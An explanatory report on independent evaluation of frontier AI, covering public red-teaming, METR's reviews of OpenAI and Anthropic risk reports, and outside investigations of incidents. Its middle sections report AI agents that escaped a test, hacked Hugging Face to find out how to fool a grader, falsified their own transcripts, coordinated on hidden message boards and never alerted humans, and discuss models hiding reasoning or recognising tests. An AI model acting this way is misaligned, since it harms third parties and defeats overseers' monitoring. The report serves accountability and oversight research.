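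Public red-teaming events are open to people with no research background. In September and October 2024, the nonprofit Humane Intelligence ran one online with NIST, open to any adult living in the United States. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports that 457 people enrolled. Participants attacked three language models, trying to make a meal planner give harmful advice, a travel adviser invent facts and a film guide reveal spoilers. The 30 highest scorers formed the pool of testers for a second event, held at a security conference that October.

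Kennedy and colleagues, who include organisers of these events, conclude that public exercises produce meaningful results and that other countries could copy them. They don't say how many attacks succeeded, so a reader can't tell which model did worst or whether a professional team would have found more. Their most concrete result comes from a third event, in Singapore, where people from nine countries looked for bias in different languages. It produced data for new tests, which the Singapore government is working on. Members of the public can notice insults or stereotypes that a developer's staff would miss. They are less suitable for testing weapons knowledge, because it would be unwise to ask 457 strangers to extract instructions for making a weapon.

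### Freedom to publish and access to the model

A researcher with an ordinary account can publish without anyone's approval, but she often can't explain her findings because she can't switch the filters off. A contracted evaluator may get that deeper access if she accepts conditions on what she publishes.

Researchers looking for jailbreaks are better off without a contract. One working jailbreak proves that the safeguards can fail, and other people can repeat it without inside access. Failing to find one shows much less. An ordinary account is also nearly useless for finding out what a model could do without its filters, so an evaluator who wants to know that may reasonably accept some limits on publication in exchange for deeper access.

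The closed bounties are harder to defend because participants can give up the right to publish without getting the access that makes staying silent worthwhile for a contracted evaluator.

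## Having an outsider review the developer's own results

Suppose a developer claims that its chatbot can't help a beginner make a dangerous chemical. The developer says that the helpful-only version usefully answered only five of 100 chemistry questions, that its staff tried hard to get more useful answers, and that the questions cover the steps where beginners fail. A tester would ask the chatbot her own questions, while a reviewer looks for the statement that the conclusion depends on most and asks for the evidence behind it, such as a record of every prompt the staff tried. If they tried only one, the low score is weak evidence for the claim, even if the developer reported it accurately.

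The reviewer has to decide both whether the conclusion is true and whether the developer has shown it to be true. She may know from other sources that the chatbot is bad at chemistry and still think the developer's argument fails. METR, which accepts no payment for its reviews, has agreed with developers' conclusions while finding their arguments inadequate. A reader who hears only that METR "agreed" with a company doesn't learn what METR thought of the company's argument.

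### OpenAI's worst-case experiment

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI retrained the model to test whether a malicious person could raise it to "High", a level of dangerous ability defined in OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. The experiment covered hacking and biological and chemical weapons.

OpenAI asked METR and other outsiders to review the method. According to METR, the reviewers received an early draft of OpenAI's paper, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts of tests on o4-mini, an OpenAI model that had already had the same kind of retraining. They then met OpenAI's researchers to clear up questions before making recommendations.

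OpenAI kept the review narrow. Recommendations had to concern catastrophic risk and propose better elicitation or additional tests, and OpenAI had to be able to carry them out within 14 business days. METR did not assess whether releasing the model was a good idea. OpenAI's definition of an attacker also left out anyone with greater resources, such as a biology start-up that retrained the model heavily and then released the result for others to build on.

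METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. Two of the urgent ones concerned ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can find errors in laboratory instructions. OpenAI's earlier model o3 had beaten the expert standard on all four biology tests except ProtocolQA, so a model's score on it could decide whether OpenAI classed the model as High. METR asked for extra checks on the test. An earlier version had overestimated how well models did, and OpenAI reran all the models on a corrected one. METR also wanted OpenAI to retrain gpt-oss on material more like the test, since an attacker could do the same. OpenAI added a set of biology protocols into which o3 had inserted errors.

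The corrected test would have lowered the scores, while the extra practice probably raised them. The reviewers were improving the measurement, regardless of whether the scores rose or fell.

OpenAI said it had incorporated nine of the 17 recommendations. METR counted eight as implemented and another as partly addressed, which may explain the difference. In the partly addressed recommendation, which was urgent, METR had asked for clear criteria for classing a model as High. OpenAI replied that it used "a holistic process". When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not disclose them or explain how it chose them.

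The reviewers had helped OpenAI measure the model more accurately, but they couldn't compare the measurement with the threshold the model was supposed to stay below. A company that keeps its threshold secret can move it after seeing the score. Nothing suggests that OpenAI did so, but outsiders could rule it out only if one of them had received the threshold beforehand. METR suggested that the developer regularly update its thresholds and share them before any test that uses them.

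METR published its account on 23 October, about eleven weeks after people could first download the model. It had signed a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. OpenAI asked it to remove a reference to differences between the published paper and an earlier draft, because the company considers such drafts confidential. METR said its conclusions had not changed. But the reference was in the passage on the criteria for High, so readers lost some detail about the recommendation METR was least satisfied with.

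### Anthropic's sabotage report

METR saw much more of Anthropic's evidence in its next review. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argued in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low, though not negligible, risk of sabotage. They defined sabotage as a model acting on its own, against people's intentions, in a way that contributes to a later catastrophe, for example by poisoning the training data of future models. Anthropic published the report in October 2025 as practice for obligations that its safety policy might later impose, along with one review by its staff and one by METR.

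Anthropic's argument relied heavily on the claims that Opus 4 makes too many mistakes on long, complex tasks, can't reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and probably has no dangerous goals that persist from one conversation to the next.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes a process that began on 20 August and went through several drafts. METR read the full report, the draft of the internal review, sample data from earlier tests of the model's alignment, and internal evidence about the model's ability to act autonomously. It also gave Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that its judgement would depend on. For example, METR asked Anthropic to confirm that nobody had trained the model to conceal an ability, and that METR was reading the model's actual reasoning, not a summary.

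In one answer, Anthropic indicated that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because a model penalized for writing "I'll cheat here" may learn to cheat without writing it. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Anthropic had overlooked this possibility, and an outsider testing the finished model would have had great difficulty discovering it.

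METR's main disagreement was on the same subject. Anthropic thought Opus 4 would have to reason in writing to work out how to hide bad motives, so monitors would probably notice. METR replied that training might have taught the model to conceal simple things "instinctually". For example, it might recognise a test and behave well without writing that it had noticed. Anthropic had relied heavily on the model's good behaviour in tests, and METR thought Anthropic had overstated how far it could rule out this explanation for that behaviour.

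METR still agreed that the risk was low, mainly because Opus 4 was not very capable. It gave each claim separate grades for the quality of the information, the quality of the reasoning and METR's own agreement, so readers can see where it had doubts. METR called an issue "significant" if the issue made a claim meaningfully less certain, and "critical" if the issue was likely to change the report's main conclusion. It found no critical issues.

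An earlier version of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the published version lists three significant issues and nine minor ones. Anthropic had fixed many of the earlier issues, and some of those in the published version were new. The published review therefore shows only part of what METR found wrong with the drafts.

METR couldn't verify everything it was told. Anthropic gave it estimates of how much more computing effort had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models, but METR had no direct way to check them. To check Anthropic's answers to the checklist, METR asked to interview employees who hadn't seen them. Anthropic called for volunteers on its internal messaging system and let METR contact other staff privately, but METR had completed only one interview when it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, though one employee can't know about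 everything on the list. METR also couldn't publish Anthropic's answers.

Some of Anthropic's evidence was that it had not found any worrying incidents. METR recommended that the company put more effort into recording incidents and share the records with reviewers. Without those records, a reviewer can't easily tell whether there were no incidents or whether nobody was looking for them.

### Right conclusion, inadequate evidence

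METR next reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic sent one version in February 2026 and a revised one in March, and METR published a review of each. In both versions of its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found the evidence generally clear but wanted more analysis in places. Readers can therefore compare METR's opinion before and after Anthropic's changes, which they couldn't do in 2025.

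METR was much more critical in May. Anthropic had argued in its February 2026 Risk Report that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Its evidence included a survey about how its staff used the model. METR (2026) wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion."

METR criticised the size of the survey, the wording of its questions and the lack of detail in the answer options. Its own research had shown that people struggle to answer surveys like this accurately. A small sample is a particular problem when the worrying answer might be rare. Suppose a quarter of a company's researchers think a model could replace a junior colleague. If the company asks ten of them at random, there is about a 6% chance that all ten will say no.

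Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no", which made the result look more reassuring. The survey was small, so one answer was a noticeable share of the evidence. More basically, METR thought Anthropic had overlooked that AI could substantially speed up AI research, and so add to the danger, well before it could do all the work by itself.

METR agreed that the risk was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. The tests are the stronger evidence, since a company that had automated some of its research might not announce it.

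METR also reviewed Anthropic's planned changes to the public report. Its updated review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), repeats that the evidence was inadequate. METR advised readers to rely on its original review, which assessed the report as Anthropic had first sent it. For future surveys, it recommended that Anthropic ask more people and offer more detailed answer options. It also wanted Anthropic to report other kinds of evidence that would give an earlier warning.

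An argument is worth criticising even when its conclusion is true, because the developer is likely to use the same kind of argument for its next model. A survey that couldn't have detected a problem with Opus 4.6 would be just as reassuring about a model that could automate research.

METR's reviews dealt with sabotage and automated research. SecureBio did a pilot review of the chapter on biological and chemical weapons.

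Anthropic has not firmly committed to continuing such reviews. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that the company's current safety policy provides for a risk report every three to six months, but that Anthropic says only that it will "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive public review by outsiders.

### Four companies in one report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, is a risk assessment that METR wrote itself instead of commenting on a developer's. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR read their internal models' unedited reasoning. They also told it what the models could do, how they were monitored, and how quickly they were improving. METR combined this with published system cards, its own tests, and findings from a red-teaming exercise at Anthropic.

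METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR then wrote a single public report. It sent the companies a draft a week before publication and made small corrections and additions in response to their comments. The companies had no right to approve the report, whereas OpenAI had been able to withhold approval of METR's whole account of the gpt-oss review.

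METR sorted its evidence into means (what harmful actions the companies' agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether the safeguards would stop them). It found that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment. But they lacked the means to make one highly robust, so a determined effort to find it and shut it down would probably have succeeded. METR expected this to change substantially within months and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

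Because METR was assessing companies, it didn't have to wait for a launch. It could examine a model that a company was using internally and might never sell.

The report is unusually frank about its own weaknesses. METR let any company leave the pilot without public notice until that company approved non-public information for the report. A company could have read its private report, learned that its monitoring was much worse than it had thought, and left, and the public would have received a report on only the other companies. Four companies finished the pilot, but readers can't rule out that another started it and withdrew.

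METR mentioned a redaction only when it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, so a regulator could not have learned from its review which of the four had the worst monitoring. METR admitted that its need for good working relationships had affected some of these decisions, but it stood by its conclusions.

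### Two reviews of the August 2026 report

In August 2026 Anthropic raised its risk estimate for misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*. Its new risk report covered Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. METR reviewed two chapters of the report and had very different access for each.

METR reviewed the chapter on misalignment using only Anthropic's internal version of the report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) calls this work "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication but redacted nothing, and the reviewers say they didn't change any conclusions during the company's publication review. The heading in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* describes METR as questioning the method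 while affirming that the risk was low. Reviewers who have only the report can find faults in its reasoning, but they are much less likely to discover that a stated fact is wrong, as METR did in 2025 by asking about the model's training.

The chapter on automated research received a far more thorough review. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and had access to interviews with staff, results from unreleased models, and information about training and computing power. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but it also thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold by then.

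METR had read both the public and private versions of the chapter. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research a good deal, though by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From the private figures, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement was defensible, since 1.97 is less than two and Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. But only someone who had read both versions could have told the public how close the estimate was to two.

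METR published its own estimate on the same day as the review. It judged that by October, Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae reports that the system card for another model, Haiku 5.5, had put the figure at 1.7 times. METR's figure was higher because it included data from models that Anthropic hadn't released. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff had said that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount.

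Readers can check little of METR's review. According to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions freely but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic allowed METR to say so, and METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR.

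His argument is reasonable, but it applies most strongly to the evidence reviewers need most. In 2025 Anthropic made relatively small cuts to its sabotage report, and METR thought they were justified. A year later METR saw much more material, and the public had to take far more on trust.

### When the tests themselves are weak

Even with complete records, an outside reviewer's judgement is limited by the quality of the developer's tests. Redwood Research, a group that studies AI safety, argues that developers' alignment assessments are less reliable than their system cards and risk reports suggest. Models probably recognise many of the tests, testers may not have brought out the models' full ability, and a model might deliberately do badly. Redwood notes that METR's Frontier Risk Report also relies on such assessments, although METR expresses more uncertainty about them than the companies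 do.

A reviewer can point out such weaknesses but may need a new test to find out whether they matter. In 2025 METR considered running its own evaluation of the monitors that Anthropic used to catch misbehaviour. It dropped the idea because its examples didn't closely match the behaviour the monitors were meant to detect. Building a better set would have taken more work and probably more help from Anthropic.

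In May 2026, METR dismissed Anthropic's staff survey but still accepted the conclusion, partly because it had tested Opus 4.6 itself. A reviewer without her own test results would have had much less reason to accept it.

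## Bringing in outsiders after an incident

Outsiders brought in after an incident have to establish facts, whereas reviewers of a risk report have to judge a prediction. But the developer holds most of the evidence about the incident and has an obvious interest in how people interpret it.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software flaws when many of the agents escaped the test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, OpenAI took at least a week to realise that its models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. OpenAI then asked METR to examine how the agents had behaved.

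### Two days that became six

The team had two METR employees and one Redwood Research employee working under contract to METR. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their work almost day by day. On 29 July, the team and OpenAI agreed on seven questions about the agents' behaviour between 26 June and 13 July, a period OpenAI had chosen. The team used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models and planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices.

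Their evidence came from transcripts, each recording a single agent's actions and written reasoning, and from a message board. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but the agents had found a way to leave messages in software they all used.

The team started with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected and a partial copy of the board. They asked for more, and OpenAI supplied about 200 more transcripts and, late on the last day, the full copy of the board. In the draft they submitted on 1 August, the investigators said they couldn't draw confident conclusions because they didn't know how complete the data was. OpenAI invited them back, and the investigators offered either to wait for a much broader dataset or to carry on with what they had and describe the gaps. OpenAI chose the second option because collecting the rest would take much longer.

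On the second visit, on 5 and 6 August, OpenAI explained that it had found the transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in. To test how much this search had missed, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could find which agents had written only three of those. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

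OpenAI then collected a better set of transcripts and invited the team back for 15 and 16 August. This time it used a much simpler rule, selecting every transcript from the test that mentioned the main message board, which produced 1,196. With the earlier ones, the team had about 1,300. When they repeated their check with 100 random messages, they traced 93 to the exact action that had posted them and identified who had probably posted six more.

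The fuller data produced two findings that a report based on the two planned days would have missed. The investigators had thought that "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing on the board, was a stage in one of the agents' projects, but it was the name of an agent that had handed out hundreds of assignments to others. They also didn't learn until the third visit that some agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts.

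### Using AI agents to read the evidence

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write). The three investigators could not read 1,300 transcripts in six days, so they had AI agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators checked where they could.

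Wijk and colleagues describe these AI assistants as much less reliable than human researchers. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and the team did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The team thought a reasonable person with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of these mistakes. They also thought they could not have done the work in the time available without AI help.

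GPT-5.6 Sol was also an awkward choice of analyst because about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on it. Its summaries often adopted the point of view of the agent being summarised. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The team never caught the model lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed.

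Some findings depend on this analysis more than others. The investigators' figure of roughly 1,200 agents on the message board closely matches the number of transcripts a plain text search returned. Their figure of roughly 700 attackers is less certain because it depends on GPT-5.6 Sol's judgement of which agents had taken part. They counted at least 96 transcripts with falsified entries, which is probably too low because the model missed cases they already knew about.

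The agents could also have tampered with the evidence. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator control over the system that stored it. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages but could not rule it out. All the falsified transcript entries they noticed were small, obvious tests, but a more skilful forgery would have been harder to find. In October METR argued that companies should protect the tools that record what agents do as carefully as they protect critical security systems.

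### What the public learned

OpenAI itself had revealed the message board on 5 August, in a talk at the Black Hat security conference, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The outsiders found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents had joined the attack. Only one or two agents were previously thought to be responsible, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

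The investigators, Wijk and colleagues, also concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the test would be marked. This differed from The Decoder's July report, based on OpenAI's disclosure, that the agents broke in to steal the solutions.

Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could complete in the intended way. The test's creators estimate that this is true of 30% to 40% of its targets. The agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers anyway. But they had read the paper describing the test, and they assumed in their reasoning that an automatic marker would check how they got each answer and fail them for cheating, so hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face to find clues about how to fool the marker. OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the answers they already had would have passed.

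The agents' motive affects how a developer should prevent a repeat. If they were trying to get the solutions, OpenAI might have prevented the attack by storing the solutions more securely. More secure storage would not have helped much if the agents could already produce the solutions and were trying to disguise how they had got them.

The transcripts are also evidence of how the agents behaved as a group. Of 533 agents active on the board when the attack began to spread, more than 90% quickly joined. Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, then continued because others were doing it or because the results might help everyone. A search found between three and six real examples of agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did.

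### Two reports on the same day

OpenAI published its own 37-page technical report on 26 August, the same day the outsiders published their 91-page report. The outsiders had not seen OpenAI's report and had no mandate to check it. OpenAI's report drew partly on the outsiders' investigation, and the outsiders relied on timelines from OpenAI and Hugging Face for some technical details of the break-in. Agreement between the two reports on those details is therefore not independent confirmation.

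OpenAI's public account covers a longer period. In the Black Hat talk, OpenAI said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and that they continued to break into its own systems after 13 July. Both subjects were outside the investigators' remit, as was whether the agents had used the same board to attack anyone besides Hugging Face.

One episode in the outsiders' timeline reflects poorly on OpenAI. On 4 July, agents caused an outage in the shared software they later used for the message board. OpenAI began a security investigation, paused some tests and replaced the software with a fresh copy. It approved a restart on 7 July, and the attack on Hugging Face's systems escalated four days later. OpenAI may have had good reasons to think it had fixed the problem. The investigators did not judge the decision to restart, because their agreement excluded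 assessing the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and of its own investigation.

They also had to rely on OpenAI's account of much of what happened before the restart. They saw one transcript from that period, and OpenAI attested that they were not missing any critical steps.

### What OpenAI could remove or influence

OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from the outside investigators' report, except a general description of the scope and terms of the work. The private version they gave OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to thirty to protect its intellectual property. The investigators paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases, so readers can still tell which words are the agents' own.

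OpenAI also removed some figures and some information about how it had trained and used the main model involved. According to a statement on the first page, OpenAI removed nothing important to the authors' conclusions, apart from the redactions noted in the text. That is reassuring about those conclusions, but the missing training details could still matter a great deal to someone asking why the model behaved as it did, a question the investigation did not cover.

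After several rounds of comments from OpenAI, the authors made corrections and changed the report's "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone". Readers can't tell whether a sentence has been softened, as they could tell that text had been removed if the authors marked the redaction. The report lists the dates on which OpenAI sent comments, but not what the authors changed in response.

In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues write that they were "consciously aware" that their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected judgement calls they made while drafting, editing and agreeing redactions. They still stand by their substantive claims and conclusions. They also praise OpenAI for sharing more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, answering questions during a busy period and letting them run an unusually large amount of analysis, and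 say the exercise "sets an excellent precedent".

The report's main findings are unflattering to OpenAI, which is some evidence that the authors did not suppress much. But worry about future invitations would, if anything, have made their wording milder, so readers should give more weight to the numbers and the description of events than to the tone.

A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, the copy of the report on the online forum LessWrong, criticized only OpenAI, for setting "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted outsiders to have the same access and editorial independence as the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates plane crashes in the United States. Aircraft manufacturers give the NTSB technical help, but they can't veto its reports or keep investigators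 away by declining to invite them.

### METR's proposal and this case

On 28 July, the day before it agreed terms with OpenAI, METR published a proposal for investigations of this kind. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to keep systematic records of incidents in which agents act against people's intentions, and to investigate the most serious ones in depth. It also wants independent researchers to lead those investigations or at least review them thoroughly. METR had documented 44 such incidents in its Frontier Risk Report in May.

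The table compares the main points of the proposal with what happened at OpenAI.

| METR's proposal | The Hugging Face investigation |
|---|---|
| Outsiders lead the investigation or review the developer's | Outsiders ran a narrower one alongside OpenAI's and did not review OpenAI's |
| Which models took part, and in what conditions? | Answered |
| How did the agents' reasoning develop, and did they collaborate or conceal anything? | Answered |
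| Which safeguards were active? | Hacking filters were off for the test; the effectiveness of safeguards was out of scope |
| Would the agents have done something worse in other circumstances? | Out of scope |
| How did training lead to the behaviour? | Out of scope |
| Would the developer's planned fixes work? | Out of scope |
| Ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol only |
| Complete transcripts | Nearly complete by the third visit |
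| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers |
| Ability to search the training data | Not part of the agreed work |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site, four weeks from agreement to publication |

The investigators gave a good account of what the agents had done but learned very little about why OpenAI's training had produced agents that would do it, which matters more for predicting the next incident. About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI said it had since deactivated, encrypted and closed to its own researchers. Locking up a model that has just attacked another company is sensible, but it also kept the investigators from testing what else the model might have done.

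OpenAI also asked the investigators whether the design of the test had contributed to the misbehaviour. They answered that it had, because impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat. The question was fair, but because training was out of scope, the report covers the test's faults in much more depth than the model's.

METR accepted in its proposal that a narrower first investigation could give the public basic facts sooner, and the work at OpenAI fits that description. The proposal also covers how investigators should share their findings. OpenAI privately received a fuller version of the findings, and the public received an edited version four weeks after the work began.

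METR followed up in October, reporting that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal system for monitoring its agents and had found several new weaknesses. METR's president, Chris Painter, also submitted written testimony about the incident to the US Senate, which can question OpenAI without the company's invitation.

### The inquiry into Anthropic's incidents

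METR is running a second investigation, into the cases where Claude models broke into real organisations during tests built by an outside firm. Anthropic set out some of the terms on 9 September. METR initially has eight weeks, but the two sides can extend this, and Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks it needs. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with the investigators. These terms are much closer to METR's proposal than the terms METR first accepted at OpenAI.

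The inquiry was useful before METR had reported anything. While preparing material for METR in August, Anthropic found transcripts that its July search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. A company has a reason to search its records more carefully when it knows outsiders will read them.

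Anthropic also withdrew part of its July explanation. It had said the incidents were closer to operational failures, and that the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed everything was simulated. It now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief. In one experiment, Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from points in its transcript and added clearer signs that the systems were real. The model kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had said.

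OpenAI's first account of its agents' motive also looks doubtful in light of later work. In both cases the company was trying to inform the public quickly, and a fuller investigation took several more weeks. A company's first statement after an incident is probably a better source for what its models did than for why they did it.

Anthropic published the full Mythos 5 transcript, so anyone can compare it with the company's interpretation of the incident. As of 23 November 2026, METR still had not included its own findings in its list of publications. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* points out that METR's 5 November report on Anthropic came from a separate project on the speed of AI research.

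## Writing up results and agreeing what may be published

After finishing her tests, an evaluator has to write a report that lets people who weren't there judge her conclusions. If she worked under a contract, she usually has to show the developer a draft before anyone else reads it. Even a careful evaluation can become much less useful to the public at either stage.

### What a reader needs to know

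A finding such as "the chatbot gave no useful help with the dangerous chemical" could come from one evaluator typing ten questions into the app in an afternoon, or from a team of specialists working for three weeks. The table lists what the evaluator should add to the finding, with invented entries for a test of the public chatbot.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim tested | The safeguards stop an amateur from getting useful help with the chemical |
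| Model version | The version dated 3 March, at its default settings |
| Access | The public product with all filters on; no view of the model's reasoning |
| Tools | Web search on, code off |
| Elicitation effort | Two chemists and one red teamer, 300 different prompts, ten kinds of attack |
| Time | 15 working days |
| Result and uncertainty | No useful answers in 300 attempts; a failure rate of up to about 1% is still possible |
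| Limits | English only; no conversation longer than five messages |
| Funding | The developer paid a fixed fee and gave free access |
| Redactions | The developer removed one paragraph on how the filter works |

Four recent documents recommend most of these items, but they differ in what they emphasise.

The most general of these documents is *What information should AI evaluators share?*, which the Canadian AI Safety Institute wrote for the AAIMES Network, an international group of government testing bodies. It recommends that evaluators explain what kind of user a test represents, because someone who asks once will get different results than an attacker who rewords the same question hundreds of times. If a second model marks the answers, evaluators should give its version and instructions and explain how far people checked its marking. They should also disclose their relationship with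 the developer.

The Canadian institute also wants a confidence interval with almost every score. In its example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% interval for its accuracy on similar questions runs from 74% to 89%, so another model that scored 87% may not be better.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) covers agents in more detail. An agent's score depends partly on its budget of tokens, attempts, time and money, and partly on its harness, the software that gives the model tools, tracks its work and lets it retry failed steps. When AISI raised the budget in a simulated hacking test from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. OpenAI wants evaluators to call a result a lower bound if performance is still rising with the budget. It also suggests reporting the cost per success, because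 an attack that rarely works may still be worthwhile if attempts are cheap.

OpenAI distinguishes between claims about what a model can do, how well its safeguards hold and how it compares with other models. To compare models fairly, an evaluator should use the same harness or set of harnesses for all of them. To find out how dangerous one model is, she should use whichever harness brings out the most ability. A score from a shared harness may therefore be fair for ranking models but too low for deciding what safeguards one of them needs.

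The playbook doesn't ask evaluators to disclose who paid them or to give confidence intervals, and it leaves tests of misalignment for later work.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed a 28-item checklist for developers' own reports. It covers only benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) in chemistry and biology, but in more detail than the other documents. Under it, developers should state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability, print an example question and answer, compare the model's performance with people's, and describe any notable disagreement about what the results mean. Stating in advance which results would count as dangerous would have helped METR in the gpt-oss review, where OpenAI kept its thresholds private.

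STREAM measures how well a developer has described a test, so a clear account of a bad test could score highly. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied STREAM to three reports that developers published before the checklist existed. OpenAI's report on o3 met 11 of 20 criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Developers also reported the same benchmark in different ways, which makes their models harder to compare.

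The fourth document, AEF-1, mainly covers the conditions an evaluator works under. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators, published it in December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance*. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) describes it as saying that evaluators need at least the freedom to ask the model open-ended questions and enough computing power and time to explore. They also need control over the scope of the work, the methods and the presentation of results. In every model assessment, SecureBio follows principles that expand on AEF-1.

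Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1's rules on conflicts of interest have large gaps. They don't cover evaluators who recently worked for the developer or have a job offer from it, and they allow an evaluator's donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He also argues that AEF-1 can't stop evaluators from worrying about losing access next time. Evaluators helped write the rules that apply to them, as METR staff contributed to both AEF-1 and STREAM. A report that claims to follow AEF-1 should still name the evaluator's funders and any recent ties to the developer.

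### No failures in 300 attempts

In the invented example, none of the 300 attempts got useful help. It would be a mistake to conclude that the safeguards never fail.

Suppose they fail on 1% of attempts like hers. Each attempt then has a 99% chance of getting nothing useful, so if the attempts are independent, the chance that all 300 get nothing is 0.99^300, or about 5%. By the usual convention, she can rule out failure rates that would give her a clean result less than 5% of the time, which means rates above about 1% but not lower ones.

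A shortcut for this calculation is to divide three by the number of attempts, which gives 1% for 300 attempts. To bring the limit down to 0.1%, she would need 3,000 attempts without a failure.

A low failure rate can still matter. If the true rate were 0.5%, a researcher would have about a 22% chance of seeing no failures in 300 attempts. At that rate, an attacker who made 100 similar attempts would have about a 39% chance of getting at least one useful answer.

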